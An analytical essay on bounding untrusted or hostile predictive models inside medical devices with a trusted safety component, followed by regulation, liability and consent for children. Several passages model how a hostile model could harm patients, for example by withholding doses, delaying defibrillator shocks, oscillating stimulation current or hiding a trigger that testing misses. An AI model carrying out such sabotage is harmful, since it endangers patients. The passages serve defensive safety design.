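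A battery fault put many of these devices into Safety Mode. The recall notice listed 832 injuries and two deaths. By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported 2,557 serious injuries and four deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* notice.

Safety Mode exists for failures of critical components, which should be rare. An outside model could produce bad output every day, so the pacemaker should respond by returning to its ordinary settings, and it should be able to use the model again later. The recalled pacemakers were also more likely to enter Safety Mode during radio communication, because it uses more power. A model on a phone that contacted the implant every minute could drain the battery even if it never requested an unsafe rate. The trusted part would therefore have to limit radio contact as well as the pacing rate.

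With those limits, a pacemaker could use an outside model for exercise rates. The work by Bak, Meseguer and Sun provides most of the necessary parts, but none of it put a third party's model in control of a patient's pacing.

### Opioid pumps

After surgery, many patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button on a pump. Too much morphine slows breathing and can stop it, so the pump gives a small fixed dose and then no more for several minutes, even if the button is pressed again. Patients who are dangerously sedated also usually stop pressing, which prevents further doses. This safeguard fails if a relative presses the button for them, or if someone has set the pump for the wrong concentration of the drug.

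An automatic stop deals with some of these failures. A monitor measures the patient's oxygen or breathing, and a controller stops the pump when the readings look dangerous. At least one commercial system, the Alaris pump, can already pause the drug this way. A research summary on CPS-VO, an online community for work on computer-controlled physical systems, describes how one team checked such a design. They ran a detailed simulation of a patient whose condition changed continuously, then used model checking, which explores every possible sequence of events, on a simpler model with the same essential timing. They also designed the system to stay safe if the network failed.

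One way to do this is to make each permission temporary. If the controller allows the opioid pump to run for only five minutes at a time, the pump stops by itself when messages no longer arrive. An insulin pump's temporary rates work similarly, but the opioid pump can stop altogether instead of returning to a basal rate. The patient may be in severe pain until a nurse arrives, but is much safer than with a pump that kept running. Nurses can also reverse an overdose with naloxone.

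An outside model could adjust the dose for each patient, for example by reducing it for someone whose breathing slows during sleep, but it must not be able to request a dose by itself. If the pump gives 1 milligram per dose and then waits ten minutes, a model that could press the button electronically might deliver 6 milligrams an hour, or 48 over an eight-hour night, to a patient who would have pressed it four times. The waiting time would not prevent this, so only an hourly maximum and the automatic stop would protect the patient.

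If the model can only reduce or refuse a dose the patient has asked for, even a hostile model cannot make the pump deliver more than it would without the model. It could still leave the patient in pain by refusing every dose, so the trusted part would also need to limit consecutive refusals. The automatic stop would have to remain in the trusted part, where the model could not override it.

An opioid pump is a better candidate than an insulin pump in most respects, although its measurements are less reliable. A sensor clip slipping off a finger can look like a drop in blood oxygen, and extra oxygen from a mask can hide slow breathing. The published work tests the automatic stop and the dose limits, but does not include a third party's model choosing doses for patients.

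### Brain stimulators

Deep-brain stimulation eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from wires implanted in the brain. A conventional stimulator runs at a constant amplitude, usually a few milliamps, while an adaptive one adjusts the amplitude to the patient's brain activity. Medtronic's adaptive version, which the FDA approved in February 2025, measures a brain rhythm that tends to grow stronger when movement is slow and stiff. It raises the amplitude when the rhythm is strong and lowers it when weak, within limits a clinician has set for the patient.

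These limits hold even when the measurement is wrong. The rhythm is very faint, and heartbeats, movement and the stimulation itself can all interfere with measuring it. If the clinician allows 2 to 3 milliamps because the patient tolerates that whole range, a false reading cannot raise the amplitude to 5. Insulin needs a more complicated limit because doses add up under the skin. A fixed range is much closer to being enough for stimulation, because its effects depend mostly on the amplitude at that moment.

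Limiting the current to a fixed range would not stop every attack. A hostile model could switch between 2 and 3 milliamps every few seconds, a pattern the clinician would not have tried if they tested each level separately. Limiting how fast the current can change would prevent this. The model could also drop to 2 milliamps whenever the patient started walking, and the returning stiffness might cause a fall. To reduce this risk, the clinician could raise the lower limit, or the trusted part could return to constant stimulation after a set time at that limit. Turning the stimulator off would be a poor fallback, because a sudden stop can make some patients with advanced disease seriously ill.

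The range would also have to cover every setting the model can change. Longer or more frequent pulses, for example, deliver more current to the brain even at the same amplitude.

Researchers have come closer to using outside models with brain stimulators than with the other three devices. Medtronic built a research implant, the Summit RC+S, that let research teams write their own control programs and run them on a nearby computer. These programs sent changes to the implant by radio, within limits set by the clinician. In 2024, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, published a blinded trial in which four people with Parkinson's disease used adaptive stimulation on this implant, with settings fitted to each patient. The patients spent less of the day with their most troublesome symptom than they did on constant stimulation.

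This shows that people other than the manufacturer can supply the control method while the implant enforces the limits. But these suppliers were research teams who supervised the patients closely, and nobody tested whether the limits would protect a patient from a hostile program.

### Defibrillators

An implantable defibrillator detects rhythms that stop the heart from pumping properly and ends them with an electric shock. In ventricular fibrillation, the most dangerous of these rhythms, the heart quivers instead of beating. The patient passes out within seconds and dies within minutes without a shock. But an unnecessary shock is very painful, can frighten the patient for years, and occasionally sets off a dangerous rhythm.

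The GlucOS approach of reducing a request does not work for a defibrillator, because a third of a shock would still hurt the patient and might not stop the fibrillation. The trusted part also cannot refuse all doubtful requests, as it can in an opioid pump, because refusing a shock may kill the patient.

The simple controller is not fully safe either. A rule that shocks the patient whenever the heart beats too fast will catch most deadly rhythms, but it will also respond to some harmless ones and to electrical noise from a broken wire. A predictive model could be most useful here, because it could learn to distinguish deadly rhythms from these false alarms.

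The trusted part could let the model delay a shock but never start or cancel one:

1. The trusted detector finds a fast rhythm and starts charging the device, which takes several seconds.
2. While it charges, the model judges whether the rhythm is dangerous.
3. If the model considers it harmless, the trusted part waits for a fixed extra time.
4. If the fast rhythm is still there at the end of that time, the device gives the shock whatever the model recommends.

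A hostile model could then delay every shock by the maximum, but it could not cause a needless one. The maximum must therefore be short enough for the patient to survive. The MADIT-RIT trial (Moss et al., 2012), which compared defibrillator settings in 1,500 patients, offers some guidance. One group's devices waited 60 seconds before treating rates of 170 to 199 beats per minute, but only 2.5 seconds at 250 or more. Needless treatment fell by about three-quarters compared with conventional settings, and deaths did not rise.

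Those figures suggest that a model could have up to a minute to flag treatment as needless at the slower rates, where many needless shocks occur, and almost no time at the fastest. However, the trial shows that a fixed delay prevents most needless treatment without a model. An outside model would have to improve on that result to justify its risks, and it could do so only at the slower rates.

A defibrillator can sometimes end a fast but regular rhythm with a short burst of painless pacing, a smaller treatment than a shock. A model could choose among a few approved bursts while the device charged, and the trusted part would still give the shock if the burst failed. This would be a better use for an outside model. Pacing can occasionally turn a regular rhythm into fibrillation, though, so the number of bursts would need a limit as well.

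The model should be able to send the device only its judgement of the rhythm or its choice of burst. It should have no way to send commands like the one for a test shock, which doctors use to induce fibrillation. In 2008, Halperin and colleagues used radio equipment to send that command to a defibrillator.

No published system appears to give an outside model even these limited powers. Jiang and his co-authors have worked towards model checking for defibrillators, but that would help verify the trusted part rather than the outside model. The defibrillator is the only one of the four devices where allowing an outside model seems hard to justify at present.

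### Apps that command bedside devices

Hospitals have faced a similar problem with devices from different manufacturers. A breathing monitor may detect an overdose while the opioid pump keeps running, because the two devices cannot communicate. In one well-known case, staff paused a ventilator to take an X-ray during surgery and did not restart it in time, and the patient died. A program connected to both machines could have timed the X-ray between breaths or restarted the ventilator.

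In 2009, the standards organization ASTM published F2761, a standard for what it calls the Integrated Clinical Environment. It describes four main parts:

- An interface for each device, which describes the data the device provides and the commands it accepts.
- A network controller, which connects the devices.
- A supervisor, which runs apps that read from the devices and can command them.
- A data logger, which records events for later investigation, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

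Researchers developed the supervisor into what they call a medical application platform. Each app lists the devices and functions it needs, such as a pump that accepts a stop command and a monitor that reports oxygen every second. The platform starts the app only if the connected devices meet these requirements, so a developer could write one app for many brands of pump, and the hospital could assemble the system at the bedside.

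The apps did not have to come from a device manufacturer, but the researchers still expected them to be trustworthy. The researchers planned to build each system from trusted components and to analyse every app for hazards before use. The Integrated Clinical Environment therefore let third-party software connect to devices but kept that software inside the trusted computing base.

With Meseguer's command shaper, the app that pauses a ventilator could run outside the trusted computing base. Meseguer's rules for ventilators are that no pause may last too long and pauses may not come too often. For example, an app could pause the ventilator for an X-ray, but the ventilator would resume by itself after 20 seconds and block another pause for several minutes (these numbers are illustrative). With the rules inside the ventilator, a faulty app or a broken network could not leave the patient without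 air. If the rules ran on the supervisor instead, an app that took over that computer could switch them off.

Meseguer notes that the shaper does not work for insulin pumps, because the safety of a dose depends on sensor readings and outside circumstances, and no insulin rate is always relaxed. The GlucOS dose limit avoids this problem because its baseline changes with the patient's glucose.

Messages between the app and the device can also get lost. Sun developed a component that repeats messages, and other components to handle faulty buttons. Repeating "stop the pump" is safe, but commands that add a drug would need a number or time stamp so that the device could recognize duplicates.

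The standard has had more influence on research than on hospitals. The FDA added F2761 to its list of recognized standards in 2013, and the standards body AAMI published a successor, AAMI 2700-1, in 2019. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital built an open-source version, OpenICE. But few commercial devices accept commands from independent apps. Manufacturers have little reason to open their devices to software they do not control, particularly if they might share the blame for an injury. Some have instead backed a separate family of standards, IEEE 11073 SDC, for connecting devices in operating theatres and intensive care.

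A project at the University of Pennsylvania aims to automate weaning, in which a ventilator gradually reduces its support until the patient can breathe unaided. The system would combine ventilators with patient monitors and use control methods that learn from data, with a clinician still involved. The project treats the safety of those methods as a research problem. A command shaper would help with only part of that problem, because a patient who tires during weaning may need more support within minutes, and a rule based on past commands cannot detect that.

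## Patient-built systems and the rules for approval

Many people with type 1 diabetes already dose insulin with software that no regulator has approved. They download the source code of an app such as AndroidAPS, Loop or Trio, compile it and connect the app to their glucose sensor and pump. AndroidAPS and Trio use dosing algorithms from OpenAPS, one of the first of these projects. Anyone who can edit the code can run their own predictive model.

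The projects publish source code instead of finished apps partly because regulators could treat a finished app as an unapproved medical device on the market. In May 2019, the FDA warned patients and doctors about unauthorized diabetes devices after one user needed medical treatment for repeated wrong doses. People kept building these systems after the warning, and researchers have since tested one in a randomized trial.

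### Caps and who can change them

All these apps limit how much insulin the algorithm can deliver. The rules in the table come from OpenAPS, and the other systems use similar ones.

| Cap | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximum basal rate | Holds the pump to the lowest of three rates: the user's own maximum, three times the highest basal rate of the day, and four times the current one |
| Maximum insulin on board | Adds no more insulin once the surplus still acting reaches the user's setting |
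| Low-glucose suspension | Stops the basal flow when measured or predicted glucose is below a threshold, which is 75 mg/dL for a target of 110 |

The cap on insulin on board counts insulin until it has acted, which is an advantage over the GlucOS dose limit, which stops counting after three hours. But the cap must be large enough for the biggest dose the patient may need. If the person who eats dinner at seven wants the system to cover a nine-unit meal they have not entered, they must set the cap at nine units or more. The algorithm may then also deliver nine surplus units when glucose is steady at 110 mg/dL, enough to lower it by 450 mg/dL. The dose limit would hold the surplus to three units.

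Low-glucose suspension would not reliably prevent that overdose either. The algorithm itself supplies the predicted glucose, so a faulty or malicious version could predict safe levels until the readings fell.

In OpenAPS, the function that calculates the dose also checks most of the caps. AndroidAPS checks each request again in separate code and sets fixed limits for each age group that users cannot exceed in the settings. These measures protect well against a bug or a mistyped number. However, everything runs in one app, so whoever writes a modified version can change the limits along with the algorithm. In GlucOS, whoever writes a model supplies no part of the BioKernel and so should have no way to change the dose limit. Patients could still edit the BioKernel, because its source code is public, and keeping models separate from it does not protect patients from their own changes.

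### The CREATE trial

The best evidence for open-source systems comes from CREATE, a trial in New Zealand that compared a version of AndroidAPS with an insulin pump and sensor that did not automate dosing. HealthDay (2022) reports that Burnside and colleagues randomly assigned 97 people, including 48 children, to one or the other. Time in range rose from 61.2 to 71.2 per cent in the 44 people who used the open-source system and fell in the other group. According to HCPLive's *Open-Source AID Systems Can Improve Glycemic Control in Both Children and Adults*, the groups differed by 14 percentage points after 24 weeks, which is more than three hours a day.

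Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems, according to the abstract of *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). With only 44 users, the trial could easily have missed rare harms. If 6 per cent of users had a severe episode within 24 weeks, there would still be about a one in 15 chance that none occurred in a group of 44.

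The trial shows that software written by patients can treat diabetes well. It provides little evidence about letting users replace the algorithm, because the researchers chose a single version for the trial. It also compared automation with no automation, so it does not show that an open-source algorithm is better than a commercial one.

### A user's modification: Boost

Boost, an experimental modification of AndroidAPS, aims to remove the need to enter meals. Its developer describes it in Diabettech's *Beyond Carb Counting*. The first version replaced only the code that sets the size of the next micro-bolus and left the basal rate, the predictions and all the safety checks unchanged. This resembles the division in GlucOS, except that nothing prevented the developer from changing the safety checks.

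The current version tracks a confidence level that a meal has started and doses accordingly. It also caps the insulin for a single meal and the total micro-boluses over a recent period. Two machine-learning models affect the dose. One estimates the risk of low glucose and can only reduce a dose. The other estimates the chance that an unannounced meal is starting and can add insulin. Both are sets of decision trees stored as data and read by about 50 lines of code on the phone. Neither learns while running.

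New components first run as "shadows", which calculate and log what they would have done but deliver nothing. In data from 11 people, one shadow flagged 8.8 per cent of dosing cycles as the possible start of a meal. Glucose rose substantially after 40.6 per cent of those cycles, compared with 19.6 per cent of all cycles. The developer dropped three other shadows because they added nothing useful. This is a sensible way to test software written in good faith, but like any other testing, it could miss a deliberately hidden trigger.

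Diabettech reports that people using Boost without meal entries spend, on average, about 87 per cent of their time in range and 0.9 per cent below 54 mg/dL. About a quarter of them spend more than 1 per cent of their time below 54 mg/dL, enough to have ended Bob's experiment with GlucOS. The results come from a blog, there was no control group, and the users chose to take part.

Boost also shows that a model can perform much worse on new users. The low-glucose model scored about 0.85 on a large set of donated data, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the people who run Boost, it scored between 0.52 and 0.72. Much of the drop occurs because a simple low-glucose check handles 47 per cent of cycles before they reach the model, and those cycles account for 90 per cent of the lows, which leaves the model only the hard cases. An approval based on the donated data would have greatly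 overestimated the model's performance in Boost.

### Three classes of device in the United States

US law lets different companies supply the sensor, the pump and the dosing software. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers the software. The sensor and pump have their own classifications, and all three are in class II, for moderate-risk devices. A manufacturer usually gets such a device cleared by showing the FDA that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The first device of its kind needs a longer review, called De Novo. Tandem requested a De Novo review for its Control-IQ software in July 2019, and the FDA created the controller classification that December.

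The rule defines a controller as a device that automatically calculates drug doses from glucose and other measurements, and commands a connected pump to deliver them. Among other things, the manufacturer must provide:

- clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use;
- specifications for the sensor, the pump and the device that runs the software, such as a phone;
- evidence that treatment stays safe when a connection fails;
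- a record of commands, faults and alarms;
- a plan that divides responsibility for complaints and investigations among the connected manufacturers.

Unless the FDA agrees to an alternative, the controller may take readings only from cleared interoperable sensors and may command only cleared interoperable pumps.

The rule does not mention outside dosing models. The BioKernel with its reactive safe model calculates doses and commands a pump, so it appears to fit the definition on its own. A manufacturer could try to get it cleared without any predictive model. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, and later adding a model that can deliver three hours of basal insulin early would almost certainly count as such a change.

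The model's author might also have regulatory duties. A program sold to calculate insulin doses is probably a medical device or an accessory to one, even if another program checks its output. US law classifies an accessory by its own intended use, not by the class of the device it works with. In principle, the FDA could therefore create a separate class for dosing models that run only with an approved limit on their output, though nobody appears to have asked it to.

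The FDA's *Product Classification* database has a separate code for controllers that can only suspend and resume insulin. They remain under the same regulation, but the FDA is still distinguishing controllers by what they can do to the dose. That distinction might help in proposing a model as an outside component. The easiest kind to propose would be one that could only reduce insulin, like the low-glucose model in Boost.

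### From Loop to Tidepool Loop

Tidepool Loop shows how a patient project can become an authorized product. Loop's volunteers had published their code freely. In 2018, Tidepool, a non-profit, took a copy and brought it into the quality system that regulators require, as its chief executive Howard Look told T1D Exchange. Tidepool applied to the FDA by the end of 2020, according to Braune, Hussain and Lal (2023), and the agency cleared the app on 23 January 2023 (FDA, 2023).

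The clinical evidence came mainly from patients who were already using the unapproved version. A later clearance document (FDA, 2025) describes a 15-month observational study of 1,250 people who used the do-it-yourself Loop. The study had no control group, and the FDA was still uncertain how the system would perform in a wider population, so the agency planned to order a further study once the product was on sale.

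Tidepool, which did not make a pump or a sensor, received a clearance that included criteria future devices must meet. Tidepool wrote that it could add compatible devices without further submissions, as long as it followed the agreed process. This is the closest precedent for an open slot, because the FDA accepted a test for parts it had not yet seen. But each pump must also have its own clearance, and the dosing algorithm stays fixed. To extend the idea to models, the FDA would have to accept that the dose limit makes a model's safety at least as easy to establish as a pump's.

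Getting access to pump hardware proved harder than getting regulatory approval. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that Medtronic and Tidepool ended their joint project and that Insulet put its resources into its own Omnipod system. The algorithm instead reached patients through DEKA, an engineering company that rewrote it to run inside a pump. It is now the basis of twiist, which Sequel Med Tech sells across the United States.

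DEKA did not need a new clinical trial because it could show that its version behaved like the original. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes about one million simulated days in which both versions received the same inputs. The results were equivalent on 99.76 per cent of those days. DEKA traced the differences on the remaining 2,400 or so to tiny rounding differences that pushed a number across a threshold. As with AIDANET's network, this method works only for a copy, not for a model that doses differently to get better results.

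Users of the twiist pump may soon have a choice of two algorithms. Diabeloop (2026), a French company, plans to add its DBLG2 software to the pump, with a US launch expected in 2027. The FDA cleared DBLG2 in December 2025 based on six clinical trials with 15,325 patient-weeks of data from adults and 1,594 from adolescents. Each algorithm still needed its own clearance, and patients could not get either one from a friend.

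### Changes planned in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve certain future changes along with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for devices that use AI, asks for three things:

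1. A description of each planned change.
2. The methods for developing, testing and introducing it.
3. An assessment of its benefits and risks.

In a webinar on the guidance, FDA officials explained that a change must appear in the plan and pass the tests the plan sets. If it fails either condition, the manufacturer has to work out whether the change needs a new submission. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can choose not to have a plan.

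A plan would suit a manufacturer that wants to improve its own model. For example, it could propose to retrain a neural network every six months on new data, keep the same structure, and release the new version only if it causes no more lows than the old one in agreed tests. DBLG2 has an authorized plan, but the public summary does not describe it. DBLG2 also has a module that adjusts its settings to each patient, so regulators already accept dosing software whose settings come to differ between patients.

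A model from an unknown author fits the approval rules much less well. A manufacturer could try to define the change as "install any model that passes these tests" and have a server run the tests automatically. The statute does not expressly exclude this, but it would work only if the FDA accepted that definition as a description of a specific change. Passing the tests would also be weak evidence that a model is not hostile.

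The manufacturer would have a better case if it based the plan on the worst possible model instead. It would have to show that the dose limit keeps patients safe whatever dose a model outputs, and it could then treat any model as covered. The published GlucOS simulations do not yet provide this evidence.

### Cybersecurity and products with several functions

A separate US law, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has applied since March 2023 to devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must have a plan to find and deal with security flaws, provide updates, and give the FDA a software bill of materials, a list of every software component, including open-source and off-the-shelf ones. Diabeloop supplied this list for DBLG2, along with results from outside testers who tried to break in.

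A manufacturer cannot list a model that a patient will install next year. It could list the program that loads and runs models, and describe the models as untrusted input. That reading seems reasonable if a model is only a file of numbers, but less so if the model is a program running in the same process as the trusted part, as it probably is in GlucOS. Isolating the model would therefore help with approval as well as safety. The duty to fix flaws raises another problem, because a manufacturer can block a dangerous third-party model but usually cannot repair it.

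The FDA also issued guidance in 2020 on products that combine several functions. If one function is not a medical device, the FDA assesses only whether it could interfere with the functions the agency does review. The guidance encourages developers to keep the functions separate so that this is easier to assess.

This policy suits much of GlucOS. For example, an app that displays past glucose readings could stay largely outside the review if it cannot affect dosing. The policy does not help with the predictive model. Moving the model outside the trusted computing base changes what the patient's safety depends on, but calculating an insulin dose is a medical function wherever the code runs.

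### Engineering standards

Manufacturers usually follow IEC 62304, an international standard, to show that they developed their software properly. Diabeloop used the 2006 edition with its 2015 amendment. The standard sorts software into three safety classes. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B software could contribute to a non-serious injury, and class C software could contribute to death or serious injury. Manufacturers must document and test more for higher classes.

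The parts of a program normally have the same class as the whole. A manufacturer may put one part in a lower class if it explains how the design segregates that part from the rest. The standard gives the example of running the parts on different processors that share no resources. The amendment also allows other methods that the manufacturer can show to work. This rule is the engineering counterpart of the trusted computing base and favors the same kind of design.

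However, the rule would not exempt the predictive model. Even under the dose limit, a hostile model might cause serious hypoglycaemia in a sleeping patient, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the model could never contribute to a serious injury. The manufacturer would also have to show that the model cannot alter the trusted part's memory.

IEC 62304 also covers software of unknown provenance (SOUP), which is software that was not written for the medical device or that lacks adequate development records. Many approved devices contain it, including operating systems and code libraries. The manufacturer must state what the device requires from each item, what hardware and software the item requires, and how the device handles a failure of that item. For the higher safety classes, the manufacturer must also check published lists of known faults.

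An outside dosing model resembles SOUP, and under the standard a safe device can contain parts whose history is unknown. But the manufacturer must still record each item's title, maker and exact version. Calling the model "data" might not avoid this requirement, because the standard's definition of a software item includes control data. A manufacturer could meet the requirement by keeping a list of accepted versions and having the BioKernel refuse all others. Patients could then use models from many authors, but only after someone had added those models to the list.

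### Europe

European law is stricter than US law about closed-loop systems. The Medical Device Regulation puts them in class III, its highest, while the US puts them in class II. Before a system goes on sale in Europe, an independent organization called a notified body has to examine its design and clinical evidence. Software that drives a device falls into the same class as the device. DBLG2 received its European approval in August 2025.

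The regulation comes closer than US law to addressing replacement models directly. Under Article 23, an item intended to replace part of a device counts as a device itself if it significantly changes the device's safety or performance. Under Article 16, someone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. Although the drafters may have been thinking of hardware parts and resellers, a company that sold a new dosing model for an approved pump would probably need approval for the model, even if the trusted part limited it. The rules are less clear for a patient who writes a model for their own use, because most of these duties apply to products supplied to others.

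The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs review by a notified body. The supplier must manage risks, document the quality of the training data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and protect the system against attacks such as corrupted training data. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk dates to December 2027 and, for products such as medical devices, August 2028.

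In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate revision of the medical device rules that would move these devices to another part of the AI Act, where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. A manufacturer planning a product for 2028 therefore cannot yet be sure which duties will apply.

In GlucOS, the AI Act would apply mainly to the untrusted part, because a neural network is clearly an AI system and a simple reactive controller with fixed formulas probably is not. The model could fall into the high-risk category either as a safety component or as a medical device itself. A manufacturer might argue, with some force, that a bounded model is not a safety component, because the trusted part protects the patient when the model fails. But software intended to calculate insulin doses is likely to be a medical device itself. A manufacturer could hardly meet the duty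 to document training data for a model from an anonymous source.

None of these rules expressly forbids a device with a replaceable model, and several favor a small, well-separated trusted part. But all of them attach duties to a named manufacturer and an identified product. Under the current rules, a manufacturer could probably get the trusted part cleared once, use it to justify less evidence for each new model, and offer patients a list of accepted models. A device that could run any model would require a regulator to accept an argument that no regulator has yet publicly accepted.

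### Patient choice and clinical evidence

The approved route is slow. More than two years passed between Tidepool's application and its clearance, and patients then had to wait for a compatible pump. People who built Loop themselves could use the algorithm the whole time. Boost's developer can try an idea, test it in shadow mode and drop it without a regulatory submission. He says Claude Code, an AI coding tool, helped him a lot in building the models, so more people will likely be able to make them.

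Some patients also have needs that a standard product may not meet. DBLG2 is not for children under 12 or for anyone who uses less than 8 units of insulin a day, and its makers have not tested it in pregnancy. Braune and colleagues add that commercial algorithms are trade secrets even though they make life-and-death decisions, whereas anyone can read the open-source ones. An open slot behind a reliable limit could give people these choices with more protection than they have now. For someone who already runs modified software, that limit should be compared with the caps in that software rather than with an approved product.

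For everyone else, the lack of evidence matters more. A clinical trial tests one algorithm in one group of people, and its result does not carry over to a model written later. A manufacturer could run a trial of the trusted part alone, which would show how patients do if they never install a model or if theirs fails. It could also test hostile models in simulation. But it could not provide the usual evidence that the product as used will help, because most of the benefit would come from a model unknown at the time of the trial.

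A regulator might accept this design if the label stated only the benefit of the trusted part. Patients would then know that a model might help them or make their control somewhat worse. The BioKernel could also run a new model as a shadow for two weeks and show the user what the model would have requested, before letting it dose. Heath writes that a fully automated system like King's would first need several trials and FDA approval, and the trusted part of this design would still need both.

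### Who is liable

If a patient installs a stranger's model and has a seizure that night, several people could be at fault. The model's dose request may have been too high, the dose limit may have been too high, or the patient may have entered the wrong insulin sensitivity. The log of requests and approved doses would help establish which of these happened, provided the model could not alter it.

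The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective component that it allowed someone to integrate into its device, and cannot exclude that liability by contract. The directive exempts free, open-source software that its author supplies outside a commercial activity. So if a volunteer's free model harmed someone through an open slot, the injured person might have a claim under the directive against the device's manufacturer but not against the volunteer. It is untested whether a court would treat an open slot as permission for every model.

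In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the ordinary clearance process, which dosing controllers go through, does not generally protect a manufacturer from state lawsuits. A manufacturer could warn users and ask them to accept the risk, but a court might still find that the limit was badly designed. This possible liability gives manufacturers a strong reason to allow only models they have examined, whatever regulators permit. It also gives them a reason to support a well-tested limit, which would be their best defence if they did allow other models.

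### Consent for children

An adult who compiles an insulin app accepts a risk to themselves, but when a parent installs a model for a child, the child bears the risk and may be too young to understand it. Parents already make this decision with open-source systems, often for good reasons. High glucose also harms children, and a parent who sleeps through the night because the pump adjusts itself may give better care during the day.

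The FDA's rule for dosing controllers requires the label to warn against use in children unless clinical data or other information shows that the controller is safe for them. Tidepool Loop met that standard for ages six and over. An open slot could not meet it for each model separately, so the trusted part would have to be safe for children even with the worst model. That would be harder to show than for adults, because the dose limit relies on settings that keep changing as a child grows.

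Research on children has stricter rules than treatment by their parents at home. In US trials that involve more than minimal risk, the treatment must offer the children a prospect of direct benefit, at least one parent must give permission, and children who are old enough must normally agree. A trial of a specific, promising model could meet these conditions, but one that deliberately gave children an unknown or hostile model could not.

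A manufacturer could build some of this protection into the product. The BioKernel could require a parent's approval to install a model on a child's device, and keep a smaller allowance until a doctor raised it. Teenagers complicate this because they manage much of their own treatment and may want to try a model that a friend recommends. In the GlucOS simulation, even a good model under the limit hardly helped adolescents, so parents would so far have little reason to approve one.
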